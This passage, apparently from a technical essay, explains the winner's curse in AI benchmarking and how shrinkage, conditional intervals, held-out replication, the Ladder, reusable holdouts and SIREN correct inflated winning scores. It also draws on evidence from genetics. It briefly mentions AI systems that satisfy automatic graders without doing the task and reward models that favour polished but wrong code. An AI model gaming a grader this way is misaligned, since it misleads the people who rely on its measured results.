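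Kwa and colleagues give an example in which only candidates within one standard deviation of the average have noisy scores, and everyone else's scores are exact. They state that the average true value among high scorers returns to the overall average as the threshold rises. The theorem for normal noise implies that it should instead approach the top of the noisy range, one standard deviation above average. Either way, raising the threshold never isolates the exceptional candidates, because middling candidates with lucky scores outnumber them.

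### When true values have a heavy tail

Tweedie's formula gives the expected overstatement when the noise is normal, whatever the distribution of the true values. It is named after the statistician M. Tweedie, but Robbins first reported it in 1956, according to *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011). Let m(y) be the height of the probability curve of the measured scores at y, and let e be the standard deviation of the noise.

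1. The height m(y) is a sum over all true values t. Each term is the frequency of t multiplied by the height of the noise curve at y − t.
2. For normal noise, the slope of the noise curve at y − t is its height times (t − y)/e². The slope m′(y) is therefore the same sum as before, with each term multiplied by (t − y)/e².
3. Dividing by m(y) turns the sum into an average over the candidates that scored y. Hence m′(y)/m(y) equals (average true value at score y, minus y)/e².

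Rearranging gives

average true value at score y = y + e² × m′(y)/m(y)

The ratio m′(y)/m(y) is the slope of ln m(y). It is negative in the upper tail, so the formula adjusts high scores downward. A steeper slope means more candidates just below a given score for each one just above it, which makes it more likely that noise raised a candidate with a lower true value to that score. The formula also applies to the winner, as long as the choice depended only on the scores.

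The amount to subtract depends on the tail of the true values:

- If the true values are normal with standard deviation s, the amount is the score's distance above the average times e²/(s² + e²). This agrees with the last section.
- If their tail is exponential, proportional to exp(−t/c), the scores inherit the same tail and the amount is e²/c for all high scores.
- If they have a Pareto tail with index α, the slope is about −(α + 1)/y and the amount is about e²(α + 1)/y, which shrinks as the score grows.

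The next table gives the amounts when both the true values and the noise have a standard deviation of 1.

| Score above average | Subtract: normal true values | Laplace | Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

When a result is far above comparable results, the assumed tail of the true values can affect the estimate more than anything else in the calculation. Suppose a method scores 20 points above the average of comparable methods on a 600-question test with 2 points of noise. If true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best estimate of the method's real lead is 4 points. If true values have a Pareto tail with index 3, the best estimate is about 19 points. The normal assumption makes a real lead of 20 points practically impossible, so the formula attributes most of the observed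 lead to luck.

When true values have heavy tails, a larger field reduces the winner's overstatement. When true values and noise are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, the overstatement averages 1.8 with 100 candidates and 2.3 with 1,000. If the true values are instead Pareto with index 3 and the same standard deviation, the average has fallen to about 0.3 by 1,000 candidates, because the winner's true value is so far ahead of the others that noise rarely affects who wins.

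Deng, Lu and colleagues (2019) conclude in *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing* that companies testing changes to their websites hardly need to discount the large measured effects of breakthrough features. Their data and the Amazon data analysed in *Empirical Bayes for Large-scale Randomized Experiments* (2020) both suggest heavier tails than a normal distribution has.

Assuming heavy tails improves some predictions and worsens others, as a small example from baseball shows. Pericchi and Perez (2026) reanalyse the batting averages of 18 players in 1970 in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*. Roberto Clemente led with 0.400 after his first 45 turns at bat, when the group's average was 0.265. Assuming that the players' true averages follow a normal distribution gives a prediction of 0.290 for the rest of his season. A Laplace distribution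 gives 0.304, and a Cauchy distribution, which has a very heavy tail, gives 0.314. He hit 0.346, so the heavier tails did better. But they did worse for two other players near the top. Frank Howard fell from 0.356 to 0.276, compared with predictions of 0.282 from the normal distribution and 0.291 from the Cauchy. Jay Johnstone fell from 0.333 to 0.222, compared with predictions of 0.277 and 0.282. Statisticians chose Clemente as an example because the usual correction had failed for him, so his case can't show how often heavy tails would help.

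When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is very large, one of them is probably extreme and the other ordinary, as Kwa and colleagues mention. So if both the noise and the true values are heavy-tailed, an extreme score usually comes almost entirely from one or the other. Suppose both have a Pareto tail with index 3, but the noise is half as widely spread. Extreme noise is then (1/2)³, or one-eighth, as common as an equally extreme true value, so about eight in nine extreme scores are almost wholly real and the rest are almost wholly noise. Subtracting a ninth from every extreme score would give the right average but the wrong value for nearly every result, so it is more useful to find out whether a particular score is mostly real or mostly noise.

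### Which tails AI research is likely to have

The noise from choosing test items has a light tail. A test score averages many questions, each worth a limited amount, so its noise is approximately normal and can't exceed the range of the test. On the 600-question test, a single candidate has about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of gaining 10 points through luck in which questions were chosen. Even a search over thousands of candidates would almost never produce such a lucky gain.

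Luck in training is harder to assess. *Physics of Language Models* compares eight runs, which is enough to show that seeds matter but far too few to reveal a one-in-a-thousand outcome.

The largest errors in AI research probably have other causes. A program may contain a bug that inflates its score, test answers may leak into the training data, or a system may satisfy an automatic grader without doing the task. Such errors are rare but can be huge. Those that recur on every rerun are not strictly noise, but choosing the highest score favours them in the same way.

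In a large search, such errors can determine which candidate wins. Suppose all candidates are equally good, ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, and one candidate in 500 has a bug that adds 20 points to its score. The bugs raise the standard deviation of the total error only from 2 to 2.2 points, so routine checks of the noise would give little warning. The chance that at least one candidate has the bug is 2% with 10 candidates, 18% with 100, and 86% with 1,000. The winning score among 1,000 candidates would be about 6.5 points too high on average without bugs, but will usually be more than 20 points too high with them.

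Gui and colleagues prove a similar result for errors that are mostly light-tailed but occasionally come from a heavy-tailed source. As the number of candidates grows, that source eventually determines who wins, no matter how rare it is, and the winner's true value returns to the average. The same calculation limits the effect in small searches. If a fraction q of candidates have a faulty score, the faults can change the average true value of the winner among n candidates by at most n × q times the range of true values. With one faulty score per 10,000 candidates and a search of 100, this limit is 1% of the range.

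Direct evidence about the tails of AI graders' errors is limited. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open reward models gave to thousands of texts. Scores for answers written by a language model looked approximately normal, but one reward model's scores for random strings of text were ambiguous. They take these results as a sign that the errors are light-tailed too, though they doubt that the errors are independent of quality. The models they tested were also small by today's standards.

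Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, using 32 answers per question that other software had already marked right or wrong. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all involving writing code, the top-scoring eighth of the answers was correct less often than the average answer. With the worst reward model, the top-scoring program of 32 was correct 17 percentage points less often than one chosen at random. The wrong programs near the top tended to look more polished than other wrong programs, as they were longer and more often included documentation. The reward models in these six cases ranked the programs about as badly as guessing overall, so we can't conclude that a heavy tail caused the failures.

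Some evidence suggests that the true values of AI-generated ideas are far from normally distributed. Li had a language model write 600 new versions of a simple program for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for a short route through many cities. Repeated rewriting without selection made programs worse on average, lowering the score from 1 to 0.85. But the new versions had a heavy upper tail, and the best of 300 scored between 1.01 and 1.04, depending on how carefully Li tested them. On another task, packing items into bins, the same model made small edits to a program, and 599 of the 600 results were equally good. A normal curve describes these results poorly because nearly all the edits had no effect.

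Scores on a test capped at 100% cannot follow a Pareto tail indefinitely, because the tail has no upper limit. A Pareto tail is a more natural assumption for quantities without a fixed ceiling, such as how much faster a new method trains a model. The cap also limits how far a real breakthrough can score above a lucky result.

It is therefore reasonable to treat the noise as normally distributed when comparing a few dozen candidates on a large, properly graded test. In an automated search over thousands of programs, rare faults are a greater danger than ordinary noise. The top result may be a real breakthrough that needs almost no correction or a fault that deserves no credit, and we cannot tell which from statistics based on ordinary noise.

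### What evidence would identify the tails

To check how heavy the noise's tail is, Gui and colleagues suggest taking candidates whose true values are known to be low and plotting the share of their scores that exceed each level, with the share on a logarithmic scale. The curve falls more and more steeply if the noise is normal, becomes a straight line if the noise has an exponential tail, and flattens out if it has a Pareto tail.

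Working out how heavy the noise's tail is takes a lot of data. With a standard deviation of 1, noise exceeds 3 about once in 740 draws if it is normal, once in 139 if it is Laplace and once in 144 if it is Student-t with three degrees of freedom. The last two are practically indistinguishable at that level. They differ clearly at 6, which Laplace noise exceeds once in 9,700 draws and Student-t noise once in 1,050, but detecting that difference takes thousands of measurements. The candidates measured also need to be separate pieces of work, because repeated runs of one program would all share the same bugs.

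Another test is to measure the top results again with new questions, independently written code and a different grader. How far their scores fall depends on how heavy the tails are.

| True values | Errors in the first measurement | Fall of the very highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The same fraction of each lead |
| Exponential tail | Normal | The same number of points |
| Pareto tail | Normal | Hardly any |
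| Light tail | Pareto tail | Almost to the average |
| Pareto tail | Pareto tail | Some hardly fall, others fall almost to the average |

The average fall can be the same in several of these cases, so researchers should report the fall of each result separately.

Good performance in past searches is weaker evidence than it seems that a larger search will also do well. Gui and colleagues prove that however many candidates a search has covered, the same data could have come from a process in which the winner of a larger search is no better than average. Past data also provide little information about true values beyond those already seen. *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (2026) notes that one common way of estimating the distribution of true values never places a value outside the range of the observed scores, so it cannot reproduce a heavy tail.

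## Correcting a winning score by shrinkage and fresh measurement

There are two ways to correct a winning score. Shrinkage uses the existing scores to estimate how much of the winner's lead is luck. It needs no new measurements, but it depends on assumptions about the true values, including how heavy the tails of their distribution are. Held-out replication measures the winner again on test items that played no part in choosing it. This requires far fewer assumptions but uses up data.

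### Shrinkage step by step

In the earlier example, the best of 100 candidates on a 600-question test leads the average candidate by 5.6 points. An analyst who knows neither the noise nor the spread of the true values can estimate both.

1. Measure a few dozen of the candidates twice, on two different sets of 600 questions. Subtract each round's average from its scores, so that an easy set of questions doesn't count as noise. A candidate's two scores now differ only because of noise, and the average squared difference is twice the noise variance. Suppose it is 8, so the noise variance is 4.
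2. Calculate the variance of the 100 original scores. Suppose it is 5.
3. Subtract the noise variance. The remaining 1 is the variance of the true values.
4. Divide this by the variance of the scores. The reliability is 1/5, or 0.2.
5. Multiply the winner's lead by the reliability. The estimated true lead is 5.6 × 0.2, or 1.1 points.

The repeat measurement has to vary everything that counts as noise for the claim. If the analyst reruns the models on the same questions, the noise estimate leaves out luck in the choice of questions, so it is too low and the winner's lead shrinks too little.

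The estimate of reliability is uncertain. With 100 candidates, the standard error of the variance in step 2 is about 0.7, so even if the noise is known exactly, the estimated reliability could easily be 0.07 or 0.30, which would put the true lead at 0.4 or 1.7 points. With ten candidates, the standard error is 2.4, and the variance of the scores will often be smaller than the noise variance. The analyst then has to set the reliability to zero and treat the whole lead as luck.

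### James–Stein and empirical Bayes

Statisticians were shrinking estimates before anyone had named the winner's curse. The James–Stein estimator, from 1961, pulls every score toward a reference point chosen in advance. It estimates the reliability as

1 − (n − 2)/S

where n is the number of candidates and S is the sum of their squared distances from the reference point, divided by the noise variance. In the example, S is about 100 × 5/4 = 125, which gives 0.22, close to the 0.2 found above. García Rasines and Young (2022), in *Empirical Bayes and Selective Inference*, explain the n − 2: if the true values are normally distributed around the reference point, it makes the formula equal the true reliability on average.

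With three or more candidates and normal noise, the estimator's total squared error is lower on average than that of the raw scores, whatever the true values are and whether or not they follow any distribution. The statistician Bradley Efron called this result "the most striking theorem of post-war mathematical statistics". The gain is largest when all the true values equal the reference point. For that case, Gu's *Empirical Bayes Methods* gives a bound: with n candidates, the squared error is at most 2/n of the raw scores' error, or 2% with 100 candidates.

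But the theorem is about the total error over all candidates. As Gu notes, the method allows some bias in the individual estimates to improve the overall result. It can make the estimate for one outstanding candidate much worse while improving the estimates for the other 99, and the outstanding candidate is usually the one people want to know about.

James–Stein is a simple case of empirical Bayes, which uses the scores themselves to estimate the prior, the distribution of the candidates' true values. García Rasines and Young tested how well this protects against the winner's curse. In each of 50,000 simulations, they drew 1,000 true values from a normal distribution, added noise with the same standard deviation and picked the highest score. The usual 95% confidence interval around that score contained the winner's true value only 33% of the time. The empirical Bayes interval contained it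 95% of the time and was narrower, with an average width of 2.8 standard deviations of the noise instead of 3.9.

The prior doesn't have to be normal. *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* uses the formula from the last section, which needs only the distribution of the scores. The analyst sorts the scores into bins of equal width, fits a smooth curve to the counts and finds its slope. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse*, a survey of methods from genetics, contrasts this approach with methods that correct each result without using the others. The formula's drawback is that the winner is at the edge of the data, where there are few scores for estimating the slope.

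### Why the right prior needs no extra correction

Shrinkage uses the winner's lead and the reliability, but not the number of candidates, even though the overstatement grows with that number. The statistician Dawid drew attention to this puzzle in 1994. A Bayesian estimate already takes all the data into account, so it is the same whether the analyst named the candidate in advance or picked it for its high score.

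Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, illustrates this with a simulation that uses the same spread and noise as the example above. Each run had ten candidates. Senn picked one at random in 500 runs and the one with the highest score in another 500. Each extra point of measured score went with 0.19 extra points of true value for the random picks and 0.20 for the winners, and theory predicts 0.20 for both. A larger field increases the overstatement by producing higher winning scores, and shrinkage takes more points off a higher score.

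Senn explains that someone who knows the prior already knows the population of possible candidates. The other nine candidates are only more draws from that population, so their scores add no information.

Simple shrinkage is unreliable if the candidates are related in a way that the prior leaves out. Suppose 100 versions of one method are tested, and methods in general have true values that average 0 with a variance of 1. The noise variance is 0.5, the best-scoring version scores 3 and the others average 1. Simple shrinkage puts the best-scoring version's true value at 2. If all versions of a method are equally good, however, the other 99 scores show that the true value of every version is about 1. If most of the variation is between versions of the same method, Senn's formula gives slightly more than 2, because the other scores show that this method is better than most. The analyst has to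 judge from earlier experience how much methods differ from one another, because this can't be estimated from the scores of a single group of candidates.

### How a wrong prior misjudges a breakthrough

A normal prior gives the worst estimates when real breakthroughs are rare and large. Suppose 99% of candidates have a true value of 0, 1% have a true value of 10 points, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. The variance of the true values is almost exactly 1, so the five steps above again give a reliability of 0.2, but the correct estimates are very different from those a normal prior gives.

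| Measured score | Estimate with a normal prior | Correct estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 5.6 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 8.0 | 1.6 | 9.5 |
| 10.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 |

The normal prior shrinks the scores of lucky winners too little and the score of a real breakthrough far too much. The analyst could not detect this from the five steps, because they use only variances, which are the same as before. A histogram of the scores might help, but with 100 candidates it would show about one breakthrough, and that score could just as well come from a fault in the test.

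García Rasines and Young found a similar failure in simulations where 900 of 1,000 candidates had no effect. They picked a candidate after adding extra random noise to the scores. When the extra noise was as large as the original noise and the chosen candidate had a real effect, the empirical Bayes interval excluded zero 0.6% of the time, compared with 23% for an interval based on the part of the data that hadn't influenced the choice.

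In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024) study how to correct estimates for options chosen because they looked best. One application uses data on American neighbourhoods, chosen for their estimated effect on children's later incomes. In simulations based on those data, the usual normal prior reduced the winner's curse but did not eliminate it.

### Intervals that need no prior

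Andrews and colleagues avoid the prior altogether. Their method asks which true values would make the winner's score unsurprising, given that it won.

Suppose the noise is normal, independent and of known size. Given the other candidates' scores, the winner's score follows a normal distribution cut off below the runner-up's score, because a lower score would not have won. For each possible true value, the analyst calculates the observed score's percentile in this truncated distribution. The corrected estimate is the true value that puts the observed score at the median. The 95% interval contains all the true values that put it between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

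If the contest were repeated many times, the interval would contain this candidate's true value in 95% of the repetitions that the candidate won, whatever the true values of all the candidates are. An empirical Bayes interval has a weaker guarantee: it is right on average over many contests with new candidates, but it can be too wide or too narrow for any particular winner.

However, the interval can be extremely wide. The next table shows the results of applying the method to winners with different leads over the runner-up. All figures are in standard deviations of the noise.

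| Lead over the runner-up | Correction to the winner's score | 95% interval, relative to the score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0 | −2.0 to +2.0 |
| 1 | −0.3 | −3.9 to +1.9 |
| 0.5 | −1.1 | −7.5 to +1.8 |
| 0.1 | −6.8 | −37 to +1.0 |

A clear winner needs no correction, but after a near tie the interval puts almost no limit on how low the winner's true value could be. A winner that barely beat the cut-off could have a true value that is slightly low or very low. In both cases, a score that gets past the cut-off will probably be just above it, so we can't tell from the observed score which is true. The average length of these intervals over repeated contests is infinite, which is why Andrews and colleagues report median lengths.

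Near ties are also common. When 100 candidates are equally good, the winner leads the runner-up by only 0.36 standard deviations on average. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) shows the same dependence on the runner-up using p-values, which measure how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect. In a conditional test of this kind at the 10% level, the winner's effect counts as real only if its p-value is less than a tenth of the next smallest.

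Andrews and colleagues prove that no other estimate with the same guarantee is more accurate, so shorter intervals require a weaker guarantee. A simple alternative is to widen the intervals until all the candidates' true values are probably inside them at once. With 100 candidates, each interval must extend 3.5 standard deviations on either side instead of 2. The "hybrid" interval of Andrews and colleagues keeps the conditional interval within a slightly wider version of this simple one. In their simulations with 50 candidates, the hybrid was typically shorter than the simple interval. But the hybrid's guarantee holds only on average over the possible winners. If a candidate far worse than its rival wins by a fluke, the hybrid interval will almost certainly miss the winner's true value.

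Other researchers have sought intervals that are short in both situations. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) criticizes earlier methods because their intervals are equally wide no matter how obvious the winner is, and proposes intervals that adapt to the data. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, keep the stronger guarantee but select the winner partly at random, giving higher scores much better odds. This replaces the sharp cut-off at the runner-up's score with a gradual one. In their example, the ordinary conditional intervals were about six times as long as the new ones, and the randomly chosen winners scored almost as well as the top scorers.

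These corrections can change a conclusion. Andrews and colleagues applied theirs to an experiment on charitable giving, in which a donor promised to match other people's gifts on various terms. The corrected estimates for the most successful terms were below the lower end of the usual 95% interval.

### Measuring the winner again

Held-out replication works because the winner is chosen before the new noise arises. Luck in the first measurement helped determine which candidate won, but it doesn't affect the second measurement, so the second score equals the true value on average. This holds whether the search covered ten candidates or ten million. The true values don't have to be normally distributed, and the noise can have a heavy tail as long as it averages zero.

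The researcher has to report the second score by itself. Averaging it with the first leaves half the overstatement in place, and reporting whichever is higher leaves more. The researcher also has to publish the result whether it is good or bad. If researchers publish only the replications that succeed, replication becomes another acceptance threshold and the published scores will be too high again.

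An unbiased score can still be far off. In the running example, a second test with 600 questions has noise of 2 points, which is larger than the winner's real lead. If the prior is right, the shrunken estimate of 1.1 points has a typical error of 0.9 points. Shrinkage can therefore be more accurate than a small replication, although it depends on having the right prior, which the replication doesn't need.

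Holding back data also makes the choice of winner worse. The next table shows how researchers with 100 candidates and 1,200 questions might divide the questions.

| Questions for choosing | Questions held back | Average true lead of the winner | Noise in the final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 0 | 1.45 | 1.4, plus an overstatement of 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 1.36 | 3.5 |
| 600 | 600 | 1.12 | 2.0 |
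| 200 | 1,000 | 0.70 | 1.5 |

An even split lowers the winner's real performance by 0.33 points but gives an unbiased score. Andrews and colleagues point out that it also wastes information, since the final score doesn't use the first half of the data. They describe methods that use both halves after such a split and give more accurate estimates with the same guarantee. All of this matters little if new questions are easy to get, because only the winner has to answer them.

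The winner's curse returns if researchers retest several finalists and report the best retest. If the finalists are equally good and their noise is independent, the overstatement is again κ(n) times the noise, where n is now the number of finalists. With noise of 2 points, that is 1.1 points for two finalists, 2.3 for five and 3.1 for ten. These overstatements are smaller than the 5.0 points from picking the best of 100, but still larger than many claimed advances. Researchers can avoid them by naming one finalist before the retest, or by using the retest to choose and then measuring the choice a third time.

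Fresh data don't remove errors that recur in every measurement, such as the misleading margin over a badly tuned AdamW. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examine studies that use a predictive model to estimate how well a new policy would have worked. They simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities, in which no assignment could beat a random one. The usual method still gave an estimated employment gain of around 60%. Published estimates of the gain from real programmes range from 22% to 75%. Training one model to choose the policy and another, on separate data, to evaluate it doesn't solve the problem, because both models can make the same systematic errors.

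### How many items a replication needs

Suppose researchers want to know whether a new system is really 1 percentage point better than an old one. Both answer the same questions, and on 10% of them one system is right and the other wrong. If the new system is 1 point better, it alone is right on 5.5% of the questions, and the old system alone is right on 4.5%.

Score each question as +1 if only the new system is right, −1 if only the old one is, and 0 otherwise. The average is 0.01 and the variance is about 0.10. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, which requires the average to be 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80%). The number of questions is therefore

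2.8² × 0.10 / 0.01² ≈ 7,800

Of these, the two systems disagree on about 780, which the new system wins by roughly 430 to 350.

The number of questions needed to detect a difference between two systems is proportional to how often they disagree and inversely proportional to the square of the difference. Detecting a 2-point difference takes about 2,000 questions. If the systems answer separate sets of questions and each gets about half of them right, detecting a 1-point difference takes about 39,000 questions per system. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) recommends question-by-question comparison for machine-learning competitions, where the best entries tend to fail on the same items.

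Many AI tests are far smaller than this. With 600 questions and 10% disagreement, researchers have a 12% chance of detecting a real 1-point difference, so a failed replication of that size is very weak evidence that the difference isn't real.

Researchers can easily make this mistake if they plan a replication around the original, inflated result. Suppose the first test showed a gain of 3 points. By the same formula, about 860 questions seem to be enough. But if the true gain is 1 point, a test of that size will detect it only 15% of the time. It is better to shrink the gain first, then choose the number of questions based on the smaller gain.

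### Using one held-out set many times

A held-out set gives a fresh measurement only until developers change their system in response to its score. After that, the next version depends partly on luck in the held-out items. This problem is common in competitions. On Kaggle, a website that hosts them, teams repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard, so the final ranking uses separate, private data.

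Blum and Hardt describe how someone could exploit the public scores without knowing anything about the subject. The attacker submits many sets of random yes-or-no answers, keeps the sets that score above 50%, and then submits the majority answer for each item. Each kept set is right slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. With 4,000 items and 400 random submissions, a rough calculation puts the final score at about 57%, although the answers would do no better than chance on other data. The best single random submission would score only about 52%, so adapting to feedback can inflate a score much more than choosing the best of many.

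Their remedy, the Ladder, gives participants less feedback. The leaderboard shows a new submission's score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise shows the old score again. Because scores can't exceed 100%, the displayed score can rise by the margin only a limited number of times, and submissions that fail to raise it reveal very little about the held-out items. The possible error grows with √k on an ordinary leaderboard, where k is the number of submissions, but at most with the cube root of log k on the Ladder. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 therefore multiplies the bound on the error by only 1.26 instead of 10.

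The Ladder doesn't remove the ordinary winner's curse. Blum and Hardt prove that with k submissions scored on n items, no method can guarantee an error smaller than about √(log k / n), even if all the submissions were fixed in advance. In their simulations of the attack, the Ladder kept the error to about what comes from picking the best of k random submissions.

They also reran a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 submissions, using a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin at one standard error of the difference between two submissions. The rankings hardly changed. The competition had little overfitting, however, so the test shows only that the Ladder does no harm to an honest contest. Participants can weaken the protection by opening several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion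 to the number of accounts, so ten accounts require ten times as many items.

Dwork and colleagues proposed a more general tool, the reusable holdout. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes its algorithm, Thresholdout. The analyst can see all the training data but can reach the held-out data only by asking the algorithm questions, such as how accurate a model is. The algorithm compares the answer on the training data with the answer on the held-out data. If they roughly agree, it returns the training answer, which tells the analyst almost nothing new about the held-out items. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out answer with some random noise added and subtracts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

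The guarantee comes from differential privacy, a technique developed to protect personal data. It adds enough randomness that no single item can change the answers much, so the analyst can't learn the peculiarities of the set. However, *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the number of bad hypotheses the reusable holdout can handle grows only with the square of the number of held-out items, and proposes a variant that answers only yes or no. The reusable holdout also requires someone to keep the held-out items private, which is impossible if the test questions are public.

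### SIREN

AI developers now often use automatic searches to improve the instructions, or prompts, they give a language model. A search may try many prompts on the same questions and report the best score. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes SIREN, a method for reporting the results of such searches.

SIREN starts with the fixed shortlist of prompts that remains after the search. It takes questions that the search did not use and splits them at random into two halves. The scores on one half determine how much weight each prompt gets, and the result is the weighted average of the scores on the other half. SIREN repeats this with ten different splits and averages the results. It then estimates the uncertainty by randomly reweighting the questions, which accounts for their effect on both the weights and the scores. The weights change smoothly with the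 scores because abruptly choosing the top prompt makes the uncertainty intervals unreliable when prompts nearly tie. In a simulation, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 89.8% of the time with an abrupt choice and between 93.7% and 96.0% of the time with smooth weights.

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. For each subject, they used eleven open-weight models, two search methods and four search budgets, making 176 combinations in all. As a reference, they calculated what SIREN's weighting rule would give over 100,000 random splits.

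| Subject and search method | Highest score minus reference | SIREN minus reference |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | −0.20 |

The middle column does not measure the size of the winner's curse, because the reference describes SIREN's own rule, which spreads its weight over the whole shortlist. At the setting used, a prompt that gets 35% of the questions right receives only about 11% more weight than one that gets 25% right. The reference is therefore close to the shortlist's average, and the best prompt may really be better than that.

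Zhang and colleagues also compared each method's estimate with the fresh-data result it was meant to predict. In this comparison, the highest score was off by 0.22 points on average and SIREN by 0.24. Each was right in 165 of the 176 cases about whether the search had improved on the default prompt. For a developer who intends to use the top-scoring prompt, the winner's curse in these experiments was therefore at most about 0.2 points on average. SIREN instead estimates how well a developer would do by choosing from the shortlist according to SIREN's weights.

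### What each correction assumes and costs

The corrections can give very different estimates and ranges for the same result. In the running example, the winner leads the average candidate by 5.6 points, and a typical runner-up is 0.8 points behind it. Shrinkage puts the true lead at 1.1 points, with a 95% range from −0.6 to 2.9. The conditional method puts it at 2.7 points, with an interval from −13 to 9. A retest on 600 new questions would give 1.1 points on average, but any single retest could easily be 4 points higher or lower. Shrinkage gives a much narrower range because it assumes that true values are normally distributed. If the winner is a rare breakthrough, that range is wrong.

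For an important result, it makes sense to shrink the score before running a replication, because the shrunken score helps researchers judge whether the result is worth pursuing and how large the replication should be.

| Correction | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage with a normal prior | Comparable candidates, a good estimate of the noise, and normally distributed true values | Shrinks rare breakthroughs far too much |
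| Empirical Bayes with a flexible prior | Enough candidates to show the shape of the distribution | Least reliable at the top, where scores are sparse |
| Conditional interval | Normal noise of known size, and access to all the scores | Very wide after a near tie |
| Hybrid interval | The same | Valid only on average over possible winners |
| Held-out replication | Unused data, a winner fixed in advance, and a result reported whatever it is | Less data for choosing, and thousands of items to confirm a small gain |
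| Ladder | Hidden answers and one account per participant | Little feedback, and the ordinary winner's curse remains |
| Reusable holdout | Someone who guards the data | Noisier answers and a budget that runs out |
| SIREN | A fixed shortlist and questions the search did not use | Describes a weighted mix of the shortlist instead of its top candidate |

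## Replication evidence from genetics and online experiments

Geneticists and internet companies screen thousands of candidates, select those with the best scores and often measure them again. The second measurement shows how much the first overstated the effect. In both fields, results that barely passed the cut-off shrank a lot when measured again, while those far above it hardly shrank. Effects in psychology and social science also shrink on replication, but luck in the original measurement is only one of the causes.

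### How a genome-wide scan picks its winners

A genome-wide association study compares many people's DNA at hundreds of thousands of variants, which are places where DNA commonly differs between people. For each variant, researchers estimate how strongly it is associated with a disease or with a trait such as body weight. They usually report a variant only if its p-value is below 5 × 10⁻⁸, the conventional 5% threshold divided by a million. To meet this threshold, an estimate must be at least about 5.45 standard errors from zero, where a standard error is the standard deviation of the estimate's noise.

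This threshold keeps out nearly all variants that have no effect, but a weak variant passes only if noise raises its estimate a lot. By the earlier formula for acceptance thresholds, the estimate for a variant that passes is on average about 6% too high if the variant had an 80% chance of passing, 42% too high if it had a 10% chance, and 85% too high if it had a 1% chance. *Estimating the Total Number of Susceptibility Variants Underlying Complex Diseases* notes that the bias is worst when a study combines low power with a strict threshold, which is common in genome scans.

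### How far genetic effects fell

In a study of the skin disease psoriasis, researchers tested 480,000 genetic variants in 1,350 patients and 1,400 other people, then measured ten of the strongest again in 5,000 patients and 5,000 others. *The projack* compares the two sets of odds ratios, which show how much a variant raises or lowers the odds of having the disease; a value of 1 means no effect. All ten were closer to 1 in the second sample. Without selection, ten independent estimates would all move toward 1 only about one time in 1,000. The highest first estimate, an odds ratio of 2.78, fell comparatively little.

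*An empirical investigation into the impact of winner’s curse* measures the fall more systematically, using UK Biobank, a large genetic and health dataset from British volunteers. The researchers divided the data at random into three equal parts, and did this 100 times. Each time, they treated the first part as a new scan for variants that affect body mass index. For every variant that passed the threshold at least once, they compared its average estimate in the scans where it passed with its average across all 100 scans.

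In the scans where a variant passed, its estimated effect was up to five times its average effect. Since an estimate must reach 5.45 standard errors to pass, a fivefold exaggeration means the variant's average effect was about 1.1 standard errors. For variants whose lowest p-value was 10⁻¹³ or less (about 7.4 standard errors), the exaggeration was below 25%. All 100 divisions used the same volunteers, so comparing them can't reveal chance error in the data set as a whole.

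The researchers used the variants to estimate how body mass index affects heart disease, treating inherited differences as a natural experiment. The winner's curse biased these estimates, but every analysis still indicated that a higher body mass index is harmful.

### How well corrections predicted the fall

Zöllner and Pritchard proposed a correction in 2007. *Genome-wide association reveals three SNPs associated with sporadic amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* describes their method as calculating how likely the observed genetic data are, given that the variant passed the threshold. The method favours effect sizes that make the data likely relative to the variant's chance of passing.

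For a normally distributed estimate, this kind of correction leaves a result of 8 standard errors almost unchanged, but lowers 7 to 6.8, 6 to 4.6, and 5.6 to 0.5. The last figure is so low because a variant with a strong effect would usually produce an estimate well above the threshold, so an estimate just above it suggests a weak effect inflated by chance.

Palmer and Pe'er (2017), in *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability*, examined 100 published studies of traits that vary on a scale, such as height. They corrected the original estimates for the winner's curse and calculated how many findings should replicate, given the size of the follow-up samples. Findings replicated at the predicted rate in papers that used people of similar ancestry in both samples and reported their sample sizes accurately. In those papers, selection and limited power were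 enough to explain the failures to replicate.

But only 12% of the published papers met these conditions. In the others, differences between populations or errors in reporting could also have caused replication failures, so the result shows that the correction works in carefully matched studies but is weaker evidence about the rest of the field. *Power, false discovery rate and Winner's Curse in eQTL studies* reports that corrections like this one tend to shrink estimates too much, especially in small samples, probably because they reduce every result near the threshold almost to zero, including some with a substantial true effect.

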